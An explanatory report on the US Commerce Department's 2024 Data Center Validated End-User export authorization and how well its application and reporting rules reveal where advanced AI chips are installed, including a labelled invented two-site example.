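# The US data-center validated end-user authorization as a source of data on where AI chips are installed

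## What the authorization is and why it produces data

The Data Center Validated End-User authorization (Data Center VEU) lets approved data centers outside the United States receive advanced AI chips without a separate US export license for each order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, created it on 2 October 2024 by amending section 748.15 of its regulations. In exchange for a faster and more predictable supply of chips, an approved operator had to tell BIS where its buildings were, how it guarded them, who its customers were and, twice a year, what equipment it held.

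The inventory makes the program useful for learning where the world's AI computing power is. A chip maker knows what it sold and a customs office knows what crossed a border, but neither can tell from that what is running in a particular building a year later. The inventory, which the recipient files with a government, gives a much better indication.

BIS rewrote the section in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it never enforced. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, rescinds most of that scheme. The program began with the October 2024 terms, but they may not be current law.

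### How US export controls reach a chip abroad

BIS's Commerce Control List sorts goods, software and technology under Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs). Whether a shipment needs a license depends on its ECCN, the destination country, the recipient and the intended use, according to the law firm King & Spalding's guide *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* (2024). The same semiconductor can require a license for one country but not for another.

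The controls still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. If a US company sends a server to Dubai, that is an export. If the buyer then sends it to Cairo, that is a reexport, and the buyer may need BIS's permission even though no American is involved. If the buyer instead sells it to another firm in Dubai, that is an in-country transfer, which can also need permission. The controls can also cover chips made abroad, including in Taiwan, where factories make most of the leading AI chips. Under BIS's foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad with certain US technology or equipment can fall under US controls even if it never enters the United States.

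AI chips came under this system in two steps. In October 2022, BIS created two new classifications, 3A090 for advanced computing chips and 4A090 for computers and boards that contain them, and aimed the controls at China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) expanded the license requirement to cover destinations in three country groups: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). The requirement did not apply to countries that were also in groups A:5 or A:6, which contain US allies and partners.

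The 2023 rule also added ".z" paragraphs to nine other classifications. These cover products that BIS already listed for another reason, such as encryption hardware, when they also reach the performance levels in 3A090 or 4A090. In this report, "controlled AI chips" means chips, boards and servers under 3A090.a and 4A090.a, plus the related .z items.

BIS also required a license, whatever the destination, when the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS worried that Chinese companies would get around the controls by "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" and training their models there.

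BIS reviewed license applications for D:5 countries and Macau with a presumption of denial. (BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has since replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for some chips going to China.) It reviewed applications for other destinations, including most of the newly covered countries, with a presumption of approval, unless the recipient belonged to a company based in D:5 or Macau. But even when BIS would probably approve an application, the applicant had to wait without knowing when the decision would come. A company filling a large data center in Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates might face that wait repeatedly. BIS created the Data Center VEU to address this problem.

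### Total processing performance

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the operations-per-second figure on a manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. The calculation adds up the performance of all the processing units on the chip, and if a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

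For example, the SXM version of Nvidia's H100, the module that goes into eight-chip servers, peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 is roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 is also roughly 15,800. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it does twice as many operations on numbers half the size. Nvidia's headline speeds are double these because they assume "sparsity", a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. BIS counts the speed without sparsity.

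King & Spalding give the main threshold for 3A090 as a TPP of 4,800, so the H100 clears it more than three times over. Nvidia's older A100, at about 5,000, only just does. (A second test catches less powerful chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.)

TPP also converts a count of mixed hardware into a single number. A thousand H100 SXM modules come to about 15.8 million TPP. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), one of the thresholds in the November 2026 rule is 12 million TPP, which is about 760 of those modules. The accuracy of the conversion depends on how precisely the chip is described. The H100 also comes as a plug-in card with a TPP of about 12,100, so an inventory entry of "1,000 H100s" leaves about a quarter of the computing power in doubt. An entry that gives only the classification is much less precise,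 since 3A090.a covers everything from the A100 upward. TPP also measures a theoretical peak, so a chip in a crate has the same TPP as one at full load.

### What each side got

An individual license covers a particular exporter, recipient and set of goods. Under the Data Center VEU, BIS instead vetted a named company at named sites once, and exporters could then ship eligible items there under that one approval. In its press release *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), BIS described an exchange in which operators would meet the security requirements "up front" and exporters would no longer need multiple individual licenses.

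The End-User Review Committee, chaired by Commerce and with members from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, decided whether to grant the authorization. Exporters, reexporters and data centers could apply. If the committee approved an application, BIS sent a letter naming the permitted items and any conditions, and added the company and its sites to a public list, Supplement No. 7 to Part 748 of the regulations. BIS's rule in the Federal Register (2024) gave examples of possible conditions, including US inspections and a promise not to supply computing power above set thresholds to entities or countries of concern. The operator also had to agree to on-site reviews as part of its application and to report any material change promptly. BIS could revise, suspend or revoke the authorization.

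According to the Federal Register notice, the operator's national government would also need to give the US government assurances about the safe use of the technology. The press release said only that the program "may include" such assurances.

Participation was voluntary. A company that never applied could keep using individual licenses, and so could one that the committee turned down, because a refusal created no new license requirement. In its paperwork estimate, BIS expected ten applications. The program could produce reports only about operators that thought the authorization was worth its conditions, and this is the most important limit in its design as a source of data.

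The October 2024 rule opened the program to any destination where controlled AI chips needed a license, except countries in group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo. That exception ruled out China, Russia and Iran. Germany and Japan were also ineligible, because ordinary buyers there needed no license. King & Spalding listed Egypt, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam among the eligible countries at the time. Eligibility changed whenever BIS changed which destinations needed a license.

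The authorization covered more than chips. An approved site could receive anything on the Commerce Control List that needed a license for the site's country and was "necessary for a data center". The exceptions were items that BIS controls for missile technology or crime control reasons, and "600 series" military items.

### The older program it grew out of

Before it created the data-center authorization in 2024, BIS already had a validated end-user program for approved companies in China and India, which it then renamed the General VEU. BIS's archived page *Validated End-User Program* described the same basic advantage: once a company was on the list, any exporter could ship it the listed items immediately. When the new rule came out, the list held ten companies in China and one in India. Several ran chip factories, such as Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK hynix's in Wuxi.

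The two programs differed in what happened after delivery. These were the terms in October 2024:

| | General VEU | Data Center VEU |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible countries | China and India | Countries where controlled AI chips need a license, except D:5 |
| Place of use | The company's own facility, or one it effectively controls | The company's own facility in an authorized destination |
| In-country transfer | Available under the authorization | Only to another authorized site of the same company |
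| Reexport by the approved company | Needs separate permission | Needs separate permission |
| Reports by reexporters | Once a year | Twice a year |
| Regular reports by the approved company | None in the general rules | Twice a year |

The last row matters most here. Under the General VEU, the periodic reports came from companies that shipped goods from one foreign country to another. The Data Center VEU added a report from the party that had the equipment in its building.

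The tighter transfer rule also makes the data more useful. If an operator obeyed it, a chip that reached an authorized site would still be there, or at another of the operator's authorized sites, unless BIS had specifically allowed it to leave the country or the operator had used it up or scrapped it. That inference fails if the chip was diverted, which is what export officials worry about most.

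### Permitted, shipped, arrived, installed

"Chip exports" can refer to at least four different numbers: chips planned, shipped, delivered and running. Suppose BIS approves an operator in Oman to receive H100 servers, and the operator plans for 10,000 chips. By the end of June, exporters have shipped 8,000, of which 7,900 have reached the building and 100 are in transit. The operator is running 6,000 and has the other 1,900 in storage. Each figure is correct, but a total that adds planned chips in one country to running chips in another is meaningless.

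The approval letter and the public list show what BIS permitted, but they are weak evidence of quantity. The list, Supplement No. 7, had columns for the company, the eligible items by ECCN and the approved locations, but none for the number of chips. BIS could presumably set a cap as a condition in a letter, but the public list would not show it. An individual license is similarly weak evidence, because its holder may ship all, some or none of what it covers.

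Shipments were better documented. Under the October 2024 text, the exporter had to give the data center written notice of what it was sending, with the ECCNs, either for each shipment or for several at once. Both sides had to keep the notices, so an inspector could compare the two sets. Reexporters also reported quantities to BIS. The data center's own reports covered the dates when it received eligible items and who took delivery.

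In the October 2024 text, the closest thing to a record of installed chips was "a record of current inventory of eligible items received". An inventory normally also includes spares, broken units and servers still in their boxes. BIS asked for the information "as appropriate", so different operators could report in different detail. If BIS lifted the license requirement for an item, or the item became eligible for a license exception, the operator was no longer bound by the conditions attached to it and could stop reporting a chip that was still installed. BIS kept the right to review the old shipping records, but those would show only that the chip had been delivered.

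## What a data center discloses before approval

BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists what an application to the program had to contain. The October 2024 version had seven items for both validated end-user programs and ten more for data centers only. (BIS edited the list in January 2025, along with the rest of the program.)

The list was a minimum, because BIS could also ask for more information while it evaluated an application. BIS did not routinely require information that is missing from the list, but it may have obtained it from a particular applicant.

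### Sites

The addresses are the most useful part of the application for locating chips. An applicant had to give the company's full physical address, not just a post office box. A company with several locations had to list every physical address "in the eligible destination". Applicants also had to give the address of each place where they would use the items, if that was different. A company with a head office in Riyadh and server halls in Dammam would have had to list both.

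How much this revealed depends on what "eligible destination" means. In BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, which sets up the program, it is a country. In BIS's *Validated End-User Program FAQs*, most of which BIS wrote for the older General VEU, it is a facility that BIS has approved. The country reading fits the application list better, since BIS asked for addresses located "in" the destination. If the term means a country, an operator had to disclose even the sites there for which it wanted no authorization. If it means a facility, the operator disclosed only the sites it chose to include, a choice applicants had according to the FAQs.

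Neither reading covers data centers in other countries. Each authorization was specific to one country, so an operator with data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could apply for an authorization in the Emirates and leave its Saudi data centers out of the application.

An address can also be too vague. A campus may have several buildings at one address, and one building may hold several operators' machines. The older entries on the public list vary a lot in detail. The entry for AMD's Shanghai site gives building numbers and a unit number, while the entry for Samsung's Xi'an factory gives only a street address. BIS did not ask data centers for coordinates, building plans or floor area.

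### Planned chips and computing power

Applicants had to list the items they wanted to receive, with their descriptions, classifications (down to the subparagraph where appropriate), performance specifications and intended uses. They also had to describe the controlled items the data center needed and explain why. This is much more informative than a classification alone, because an official could use the performance figures to tell an H100 module from the slower H100 plug-in card.

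If BIS had already classified a product, the applicant could instead give its number in the Commodity Classification Automated Tracking System, which BIS uses for official classification rulings. BIS would lose little information about the hardware, because it could presumably look the product up. But taken literally, this option let the number replace everything in that item of the list, including the intended use.

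BIS did not ask applicants how many chips they wanted. An operator could name the exact server model and explain the need for it without saying whether it planned to install 100 servers or 10,000.

The technology control plan came closest to including a quantity. Companies normally write such a plan to explain how they will keep controlled technology away from unauthorized people. BIS wanted a data center's plan to describe "how much compute is required for the various end uses involved". For example, an operator might say how much it needed to train its own models and how much for customers.

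BIS did not specify a unit for this figure, and the unit determines whether anyone can convert it into a number of chips. If an operator says it needs 100 million TPP and will use H100 SXM modules, at about 15,800 TPP each, that comes to about 6,300 chips, or about 8,300 if it uses the plug-in card instead. If the operator says it needs a million chip-hours a month, that could mean about 1,400 chips running all the time or 2,700 running half the time.

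Even a precise figure would only be a forecast. The operator might struggle to get the chips, take two years to install them, or later decide it wanted more. The application could also leave out chips already in the building. BIS asked about items "proposed for VEU authorization", so an operator that had already received 2,000 H100s under individual licenses had no clear duty to mention them.

BIS did not expressly ask for power capacity either, which seems like a missed opportunity, because power limits how many chips a site can run. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so a site with 50 megawatts for servers could run at most about 39,000 H100s at full load, and fewer if that power also had to run its network and storage. This calculation would show that the site could not support a plan for 100,000 H100s at full load, though it cannot show how many chips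 are in the building.

The applicant's explanation of its network could also hint at the size of its cluster, because a larger cluster needs more switches and cables. But BIS asked only for "an explanation of the network infrastructure and architecture and service providers", which an applicant could write without saying how much equipment the network uses.

### Security

Much of the application concerned whether the chips would stay in the building and who could use them. For each location that would house controlled items, the applicant had to describe the physical security, such as guards and locks, and the logical security, such as passwords and account permissions. It also had to describe its policies on employee access to the building and systems.

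The applicant had to summarize its information security plan, covering cybersecurity, logging and monitoring, personnel security and incident handling. A cloud provider also had to explain how it configured its service by default and how it managed the identities and permissions of its tenants, the customers who rent its machines. BIS also asked for an overview of the applicant's export control training and compliance procedures.

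These answers help in judging the operator's later reports. For example, an operator without good logs may have to guess which customer used which machines in March. The answers reveal little about the number of chips.

The Federal Register notice contains both the regulation and a preamble in which BIS explains it, and the two do not quite match. In the preamble, BIS wanted the cybersecurity plan to cover compliance with relevant standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The regulation mentions only a "cybersecurity plan". (The physical, cyber and personnel standards in BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* came later, with the January 2025 rule.)

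The regulation is stricter than the preamble on supply chains. The preamble refers to a plan for keeping out "prohibited" technology and vendors, but the regulation required the plan to keep out all equipment of Chinese origin and all Chinese vendors. Read literally, that covers a Chinese-made power cable as well as a Huawei router, and it is hard to see how a large data center could comply.

### Owners and customers

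BIS asked for the applicant's structure, ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and for any business or corporate ties to government or military organizations. The applicant also had to disclose ties to organizations on BIS's Entity List, which names foreign parties that face extra license requirements, or on its Military End-User List. BIS also mentioned several Treasury and State Department sanctions lists in the preamble but left them out of the regulation.

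The applicant had to list the data center's "current and potential customers" unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented it. The list could help BIS spot Chinese companies training models in data centers abroad.

A customer list is limited evidence, though. A data center that has not opened may have no customers yet, and almost any company is a potential customer of a cloud provider that sells online. BIS also did not expressly ask who owned each customer, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company could appear under its own name, with nothing to show the connection. The November 2026 rule addresses ownership more directly. To comply with its new restrictions on remote access, data centers must check whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

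The application also had to include a statement signed by someone with authority to bind the company. The signatory certified that the company would follow the program's rules, acknowledged that diverting the items was illegal, and agreed to on-site reviews by US officials. The signatory did not expressly certify that the rest of the application was accurate.

### How the committee reviewed an application

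In the FAQs, BIS encouraged companies to send a draft application first. BIS would comment on the draft and, if the applicant wished, pass it to the other agencies on the End-User Review Committee. The US government could also nominate a company, which could decline.

BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* gave the committee 30 calendar days to decide after all its agencies had received the complete application. Time spent waiting for more information from the applicant didn't count, so a decision could take much longer than a month. The committee had to vote unanimously to approve a company or add items to an existing authorization, but it could remove either by majority vote. An agency that disagreed with the decision could take it to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a more senior interagency body.

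Because approval had to be unanimous, each department had a lot of influence over what an applicant disclosed. If the Energy Department refused to vote yes until it knew a site's power capacity, the applicant would probably have to provide the figure.

The committee considered the company's compliance record, its relationships with US and foreign companies, and its ability to prevent misuse and diversion of computing resources. It also considered the company's "technology roadmap", which might show how fast the operator planned to expand. Supplement No. 8 did not require a roadmap, so the committee would have to ask for one unless the applicant volunteered it.

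The committee could also require a site visit by US officials before approval. The officials could check that the building existed, that its security matched the description and that it had enough power and cooling for the plan. They could not count the chips to be exported under the authorization, because exporters had not yet shipped them.

#### Assurances from the host government

The host country's assurances appear only in the preamble to the regulation, although Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported them as a requirement. The regulation required the committee to consider the country's export controls and its support for multilateral control regimes. BIS noted in the preamble that governments might give assurances on those subjects too.

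The difference may not have mattered much in practice. If the State Department thought an assurance was essential, it could vote against any application that lacked one. The applicant would then depend on an appeal to the senior committee.

BIS was less clear about which government had to give the assurance, referring in one sentence to the "host country" and in the next to the applicant's "national government". These are different governments when a company builds abroad, such as a French company building in Abu Dhabi. The preamble also gives no standard wording for an assurance, which could address safe and secure use without giving any information about the number of chips.

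#### The approval letter

BIS planned to tailor the conditions in each approval letter to the risks of the case. Its examples included inspections, limits on computing power, specific security measures, and bans on access by anyone working for an entity or country of concern or for a party on the Entity List. BIS would also use the letter to specify the contents of the operator's later reports. Two approved operators could therefore have quite different duties, and an outsider would need to see both letters to compare them.

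### Keeping the application up to date

BIS treated the information in an application as "continuing representations" of the facts and required the applicant to report any "material or substantive change" promptly, both during the review and after approval. According to the FAQs, BIS would forward these reports to the committee, which could amend or revoke the authorization.

Section 748.15 does not define "promptly" or a material change. A Chinese company buying a large stake in the operator would clearly be material. But a cloud provider gains and loses customers all the time, and BIS presumably did not intend to require a letter about each change.

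Operators had a stronger reason to keep their site information current, because exporters could use the authorization only for approved locations. An operator that opened a new building had to get BIS to add it before any chips could arrive there under the program.

No comparable rule applied to quantities. Suppose an operator planned to install 5,000 H100s and later ordered 20,000 for the same building. Exporters could ship them all under the existing authorization unless the operator's approval letter set a limit. The operator might consider the expansion material and tell BIS promptly, or it might wait for its next regular report. The FAQs also put no time limit on a company's status, so an operator would not have to update its plans in a renewal application.

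### What the public could see

When the committee approved a company, its decision also cleared BIS to publish the change to the public list, Supplement No. 7, in the Federal Register. The list contained only a small part of what the government knew:

| Subject | What the government received | What the public list showed |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Company addresses and places of use | Approved locations |
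| Chip types | Classification, performance, intended use and reason for the request | Eligible items, usually by classification |
| Quantity | Computing power needed for each use, in no set unit | Nothing |
| Owners | Ownership, subsidiaries, and government and military ties | The approved company's name |
| Customers | Current and potential customers | Nothing |
| Security | Plans and policies, including measures at each location | Nothing |
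| Conditions | The full approval letter | Some limits on eligible items |

Each entry on the validated end-user list cited the Federal Register notices that had created or changed it, so a researcher could work out when a company or site joined. Samsung's entry, for example, cites five notices from 2013 to 2023. An entry could also show that a company's sites had permission to receive different items.

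The rest of the application normally stays confidential. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind these rules, protects information that companies submit to get an export authorization unless the government decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

Exporters may have seen some of this information. Before the first shipment, an exporter had to obtain a certification from the data center, and section 748.15 required it to include "the contents set forth in supplement no. 8". Read literally, this requirement would give a company selling servers its customer's security plans and customer list. BIS did not say so, but it more likely meant only the signed statement of compliance.

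The public list could also be out of date. In an October 2024 alert, the law firm Nixon Peabody wrote that a company could use the General VEU once it had a letter from BIS, even if its name was not yet on the list. According to the firm, BIS had confirmed this in a recent case. This seems to conflict with section 748.15, which limits shipments to end users "identified in supplement no. 7". If BIS took the same approach to data centers, a site could start receiving chips before the public knew that BIS had approved it.

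## What is reported once chips arrive

Once BIS had approved a data center, suppliers could ship to it. The October 2024 text required four kinds of record: a certification from the data center, a shipping notice from the supplier, a report from any supplier that shipped from a foreign country, and a report from the data center. Only the two reports went to BIS automatically. The companies kept the certification and the shipping notice on file, and BIS could ask to see them. All four requirements appear in BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the text of section 748.15 as of November 2024, before the January 2025 rewrite.

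### The certification and the shipping notice

The data center's signed promise to follow the program's rules is nearly useless for counting chips. It did not have to give a quantity or a delivery date, and a supplier needed it only once, before its first shipment, so the same promise could cover later shipments of any size. Its main value is legal, because a data center that had signed it could hardly claim later that it did not know the rules.

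The shipping notice is more informative. Besides listing the contents and their ECCNs, the supplier had to state that it was shipping them under the authorization. That statement matters because identical chips can be shipped under different legal permissions. If a data center receives 500 H100s under the authorization and 500 under an individual license, it can't tell them apart by sight, but only the first 500 are subject to the authorization's conditions.

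BIS let the supplier and the data center decide when the supplier would send the notice, as long as they agreed in writing before the first shipment. The notice could come before or after the chips, and BIS set no deadline. The two companies could apparently agree on one notice every three months.

BIS also did not expressly require the notice to state quantities. A "list of the VEU-authorized contents" would probably include them, since a packing list is of little use without them. But the supplier did not have to say which building the shipment was going to. An inspector might have to look for that in the invoices and freight documents, which the supplier also had to keep.

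### Chips shipped from another foreign country

Reexporters had to report to BIS twice a year. For each data center they supplied under the authorization, they gave its name and address, the destination, and the quantity, value and ECCNs of the items.

Manufacturers assemble many AI servers in Taiwan and Mexico, so a server can reach Riyadh without entering the United States. Such a server has no US export filing, so the reexporter's report may contain the only figure that BIS regularly gets from the supplier's side.

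It is not clear what the reexporter should count. BIS asked for the quantity of "items", and an item under 4A090.a can be a plug-in card with one chip or a server with eight. An entry of "500 items, 4A090.a" could therefore mean 500 chips or 4,000. The value helps distinguish cards from servers. If the 500 items cost $140 million, or $280,000 each, they are almost certainly servers. The price is much less useful for identifying the chip model, which BIS did not ask for.

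The reports may not identify the building either. The address given for the data center could be its head office. The "eligible destination" is as ambiguous here as in the application, and BIS put street addresses under that heading in the public list in the Federal Register notice. One reexporter might write "Saudi Arabia" and another the address of a server hall in Dammam.

BIS was also inconsistent about middlemen. In the preamble to the rule, it included "a list of any intermediate consignees" among the required contents. These are companies that handle the goods on the way to the buyer, such as a freight forwarder with a warehouse in Dubai. The regulation itself, which is what binds companies, omits them, so a reexporter could leave them out. The omission is significant because a warehouse along the route is an obvious place for chips to go missing.

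### Chips shipped directly from the United States

Section 748.15 did not require a company that shipped directly from the United States to file a report. The wording is a little muddled, because BIS told reexporters to cover each data center "to whom the exporter or reexporter exported or reexported eligible items". But only reexporters had to file, and the required details concerned "reexported" items. A server maker in California could send 8,000 chips to Abu Dhabi without reporting anything to BIS under this section.

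The US government would still have a record of the shipment, because a US exporter normally files its details in the Automated Export System before the goods leave the country. The filing identifies the exporter, the foreign recipient, the destination country, and the quantity and value of the goods. For controlled goods, it also includes the export control classification number (ECCN) and a license code, which shows the legal basis for the export.

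BIS already uses these filings in place of separate reports for some other goods. According to its *Special Reporting and Notification*, BIS uses them to get the figures for certain international reports on conventional arms, including arms that companies export under a validated end-user authorization. It could do the same for AI chips. This would give BIS data sooner than the reexporters' reports do, since the exporter files before the chips leave and a reexporter may not report for months. But the filing is evidence only that the chips left, and the public cannot see it.

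#### Finding the right filings

Searching by license code would be the simplest way to find these shipments, but it is not certain which code exporters should have used. The Census Bureau's *BIS License Code Update* (2007) introduced code C57 for validated end-user exports to China. A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), added C76 and C77 for the two kinds of data-center authorization in the AI Diffusion Rule. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C79* (2026) still described C57 as the validated end-user code, but told exporters to stop using it for shipments to certain Chinese chip factories.

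None of these notices assigns a code to data centers that BIS approved under the October 2024 text. The most likely code is C57, because C76 and C77 did not exist until January 2025. If exporters used C57, an analyst could separate the data centers from the older program by country, since the older program covered only China and India.

The export system checks some codes against a list of permitted countries and returns an error if the destination is not on the list. If C57 worked only for the countries in the older program, an exporter shipping to the United Arab Emirates could not have used it.

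An analyst could also search by the data center's name and ECCN, but this is less reliable because exporters may spell a foreign company's name in different ways or file under a subsidiary's name. For shipments under the newer code C79, exporters must also put ".z" at the start of the goods description, which suggests that the ECCN field alone does not identify .z items. A search that ignored the description might therefore mix AI servers with ordinary ones.

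#### Other reports from exporters

Two other BIS reporting requirements could fill part of the gap. One requires exporters to report twice a year on validated end-user exports of items on the "Sensitive List", including the ECCN, number of units and country. It probably misses most AI chips, because the list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 42 countries, while the United States created the ECCNs for AI chips, 3A090 and 4A090, on its own.

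The other duty covers high-performance computers and looks more promising. When a US company exports one to certain countries, including much of the Middle East, it must report the end user's name and address and the computer's model and serial numbers. The report is due by the end of the following month, so BIS would have the serial numbers for a 1 July shipment by 31 August.

An eight-chip H100 server seems fast enough to qualify, but a newer chip can be much faster for AI and still fall below the threshold. This is because BIS measures performance for this purpose on 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and AI models mostly do not. The exporter must also give a license number, which a shipment under the Data Center VEU would not have, so BIS may not have had these shipments in mind.

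### The data center's own report

Twice a year, the data center had to report four things to BIS:

- its current inventory of eligible items received
- when it received items, and who took delivery
- how it was using its computing power
- its current customers and what they were using

This was the only regular report from the company that had the chips, which made it the best source on where they were. But BIS asked for the four items only "as appropriate", so it might use the approval letter to require far more than the regulation did, such as a list of every chip by serial number, or to drop an item.

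#### Inventory and deliveries

BIS did not say which date "current" inventory refers to. In a report due on 15 July, "current" could mean the chips in the building on 30 June, when the reporting period ended, or on the day the operator wrote the report. If 2,000 chips arrived on 5 July, the two readings could give different totals.

It is also unclear which chips belong in the inventory. "Eligible items" could mean only those that arrived under the authorization, or all items of a type that could have. The difference could be large for an established data center that had already received thousands of chips under individual licenses. The same question arises for chips bought from a local distributor. The Data Center VEU did not cover in-country transfers such as this sale, so the data center would have needed some other permission to buy them.

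BIS did not ask what had left the building. In principle, an analyst could work this out from two consecutive reports:

chips that left = previous inventory + deliveries − current inventory

Suppose a data center had 10,000 chips in June, received 2,000 more by December and then reported 11,900. That leaves 100 chips unaccounted for. The operator may have scrapped them or sent them back for repair, or someone may have stolen them, but BIS would know to ask about them.

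The reports are weak on deliveries. Read literally, the regulation required operators to report when items arrived and who received them, but not how many were in each delivery. An operator could report deliveries on 3 August and 12 October without giving quantities. To find them, BIS could try the reexporter's report for chips from a foreign supplier, but would need the export filings for chips from the United States.

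Even those figures might not match the inventory at first. If a server maker ships 100 servers on 28 December and they arrive on 5 January, they belong in the server maker's January report but the data center's July delivery list. An analyst who compared the two January reports would find 100 servers missing from the data center's list even though nothing was wrong.

#### Models, serial numbers and sites

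The regulation did not require the data center to give chip models or serial numbers, and it did not set a format. An operator could send a spreadsheet with a row for each chip, or a letter stating that it had "12,000 items under 4A090.a".

BIS has required much more detailed reporting for other goods. If a US company exports more than 100 thermal imaging cameras of certain types to an ally such as Germany without an individual license, it must report the model, the quantity, and each camera's serial number if it has one. It is odd that BIS would require less detail about 12,000 AI chips going to the Gulf.

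If 100 H100s leave a data center and 100 others replace them, the inventory total stays the same. With serial numbers, BIS could see that the chips had changed and look up where the missing ones were originally shipped.

The lack of a breakdown by site is an even bigger problem for locating chips. An operator with three approved buildings could report one total for all of them. BIS would know the three addresses from the application, but not whether the chips were spread evenly or all in one building. (BIS did ask for a count for each facility in its 2025 rewrite.)

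#### Use and customers

BIS wanted "a description of how current compute is being utilized", but it did not define a unit or a period. An operator might write that it used 70% of its computing power for training and 30% for cloud customers. Those percentages could be shares of its chips or of the hours they ran, and they might leave out idle chips.

The word "current" causes a similar problem in the customer list. Suppose a company rents 3,000 chips in July, trains a model and leaves in November. If the operator lists its customers as of 31 December, it will leave this company out, even though the company was the data center's biggest user for most of the period. A careful operator might include it anyway.

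Customers can also resell computing power. If a cloud broker in Singapore rents 1,000 chips and rents them out to 40 other companies, the broker is the data center's customer. The operator might know nothing about those 40 companies, and BIS did not expressly ask it to find out.

### How old the information is

Reexporters and data centers both had to report on the first half of the year by 15 July and on the second half by 15 January.

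The reporting delay depends on when a chip arrives. If it arrives on 30 June, the data center's report is due 15 days later, but if it arrives a day later, the report isn't due until 15 January, 198 days after arrival. For chips that arrive at a steady rate through the year, the average delay is about 106 days.

The inventories are frequent enough for a yearly estimate of how many chips a country has, but they are slow for catching diversion. If someone took chips in July, the next inventory would not be due until January. BIS could ask for records in the meantime, but it would need a reason to look.

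BIS mistakenly made the first and second reporting periods overlap by one day, 30 June. A large delivery that day could appear in two reports, so anyone adding up the deliveries would have to check for double counting.

Companies had to send the reports to a room in the Commerce Department, in a package marked as BIS instructed. BIS requires exporters to file license applications online, though. If an operator sent its inventory on paper, BIS staff would have to type in or scan the figures before combining them with other operators' data.

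The first deadline under the October 2024 text was 15 January 2025. According to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, BIS's rewrite of the program took effect on 13 January, but companies had until May to comply with most of it.

### An invented example with two sites

Suppose an operator in the United Arab Emirates has two approved sites, one in Abu Dhabi and one in Dubai. The operator, the shipments and the prices are made up.

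On 1 July, the Abu Dhabi site receives 8,000 H100 plug-in cards directly from a US supplier, at $25,000 each. On 10 September, the Dubai site receives 500 H100 servers from a server maker in Taiwan, at $280,000 each. Each server has eight chips, so this delivery adds 4,000. On 1 November, the operator moves 1,000 of the cards from Abu Dhabi to Dubai. At the end of the year, it has 7,000 chips in Abu Dhabi and 5,000 in Dubai.

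The records would look something like this, if everyone did only what the October 2024 text and the ordinary export filing rules clearly required:

| Record | When BIS gets it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifications to both suppliers | If it asks | The operator's promise to follow the rules | Any quantity |
| Shipping notices | If it asks | The contents and ECCNs of both shipments | Possibly the quantities and sites |
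| US export filing | Before the cards leave | 8,000 items worth $200 million | Whether the cards arrived, and anything from Taiwan |
| Server maker's report | By 15 January | 500 items worth $140 million | The model, the chips per server and possibly the site |
| Operator's report | By 15 January | An inventory covering both deliveries, the delivery dates, uses and customers | The number at each site, and the move |

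The first risk is a counting error. The export filing lists 8,000 items and the server maker's report lists 500, and both might give the ECCN as 4A090.a. An analyst who added them would count 8,500 chips instead of the actual 12,000. The reported values should prevent this mistake, because $25,000 is a plausible price for a card and $280,000 is not.

Computing power is harder to estimate accurately, because the cards are slower than the chips in the servers. The operator has about 160 million TPP in total. An analyst who saw only "12,000 H100s" and assumed they were all the faster version would get about 190 million, almost a fifth too high.

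The move between sites is the hardest to see. The operator could make it freely because both sites were approved and belonged to the same company. The shipping notice rule did not apply, since BIS required notices of in-country transfers only under the General VEU. The operator had to report any "material or substantive change" promptly, but it could reasonably argue that moving a twelfth of its chips to another approved site was routine.

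Even if BIS knew where each supplier had delivered, it would place 8,000 chips in Abu Dhabi and 4,000 in Dubai. The operator's total of 12,000 would match, so BIS would not notice that the operator had moved 1,000 chips from Abu Dhabi to Dubai, leaving Dubai with 25% more than BIS thought. An inventory for each site would correct the error, but it would miss a temporary move. If the operator had sent the 1,000 chips back to Abu Dhabi before the end of December, the inventory would not show that they had ever left.

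None of the required records would identify which cards moved or show how many of the 12,000 chips were running. Until the January report came in, the operator's latest inventory would be the one due in July. If that inventory covered the chips the operator had on 30 June, it would include none of the 12,000.

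## The 2025 chip-accounting clause and the rules now in force

Under the October 2024 text, an operator with two approved sites could comply fully and still leave BIS unable to tell how many chips were at each site. Three months later, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, closed this gap and several others, at least on paper. It added Supplement No. 10 to Part 748, and paragraph 10 of that supplement, the chip-accounting clause, required a chip count for each facility.

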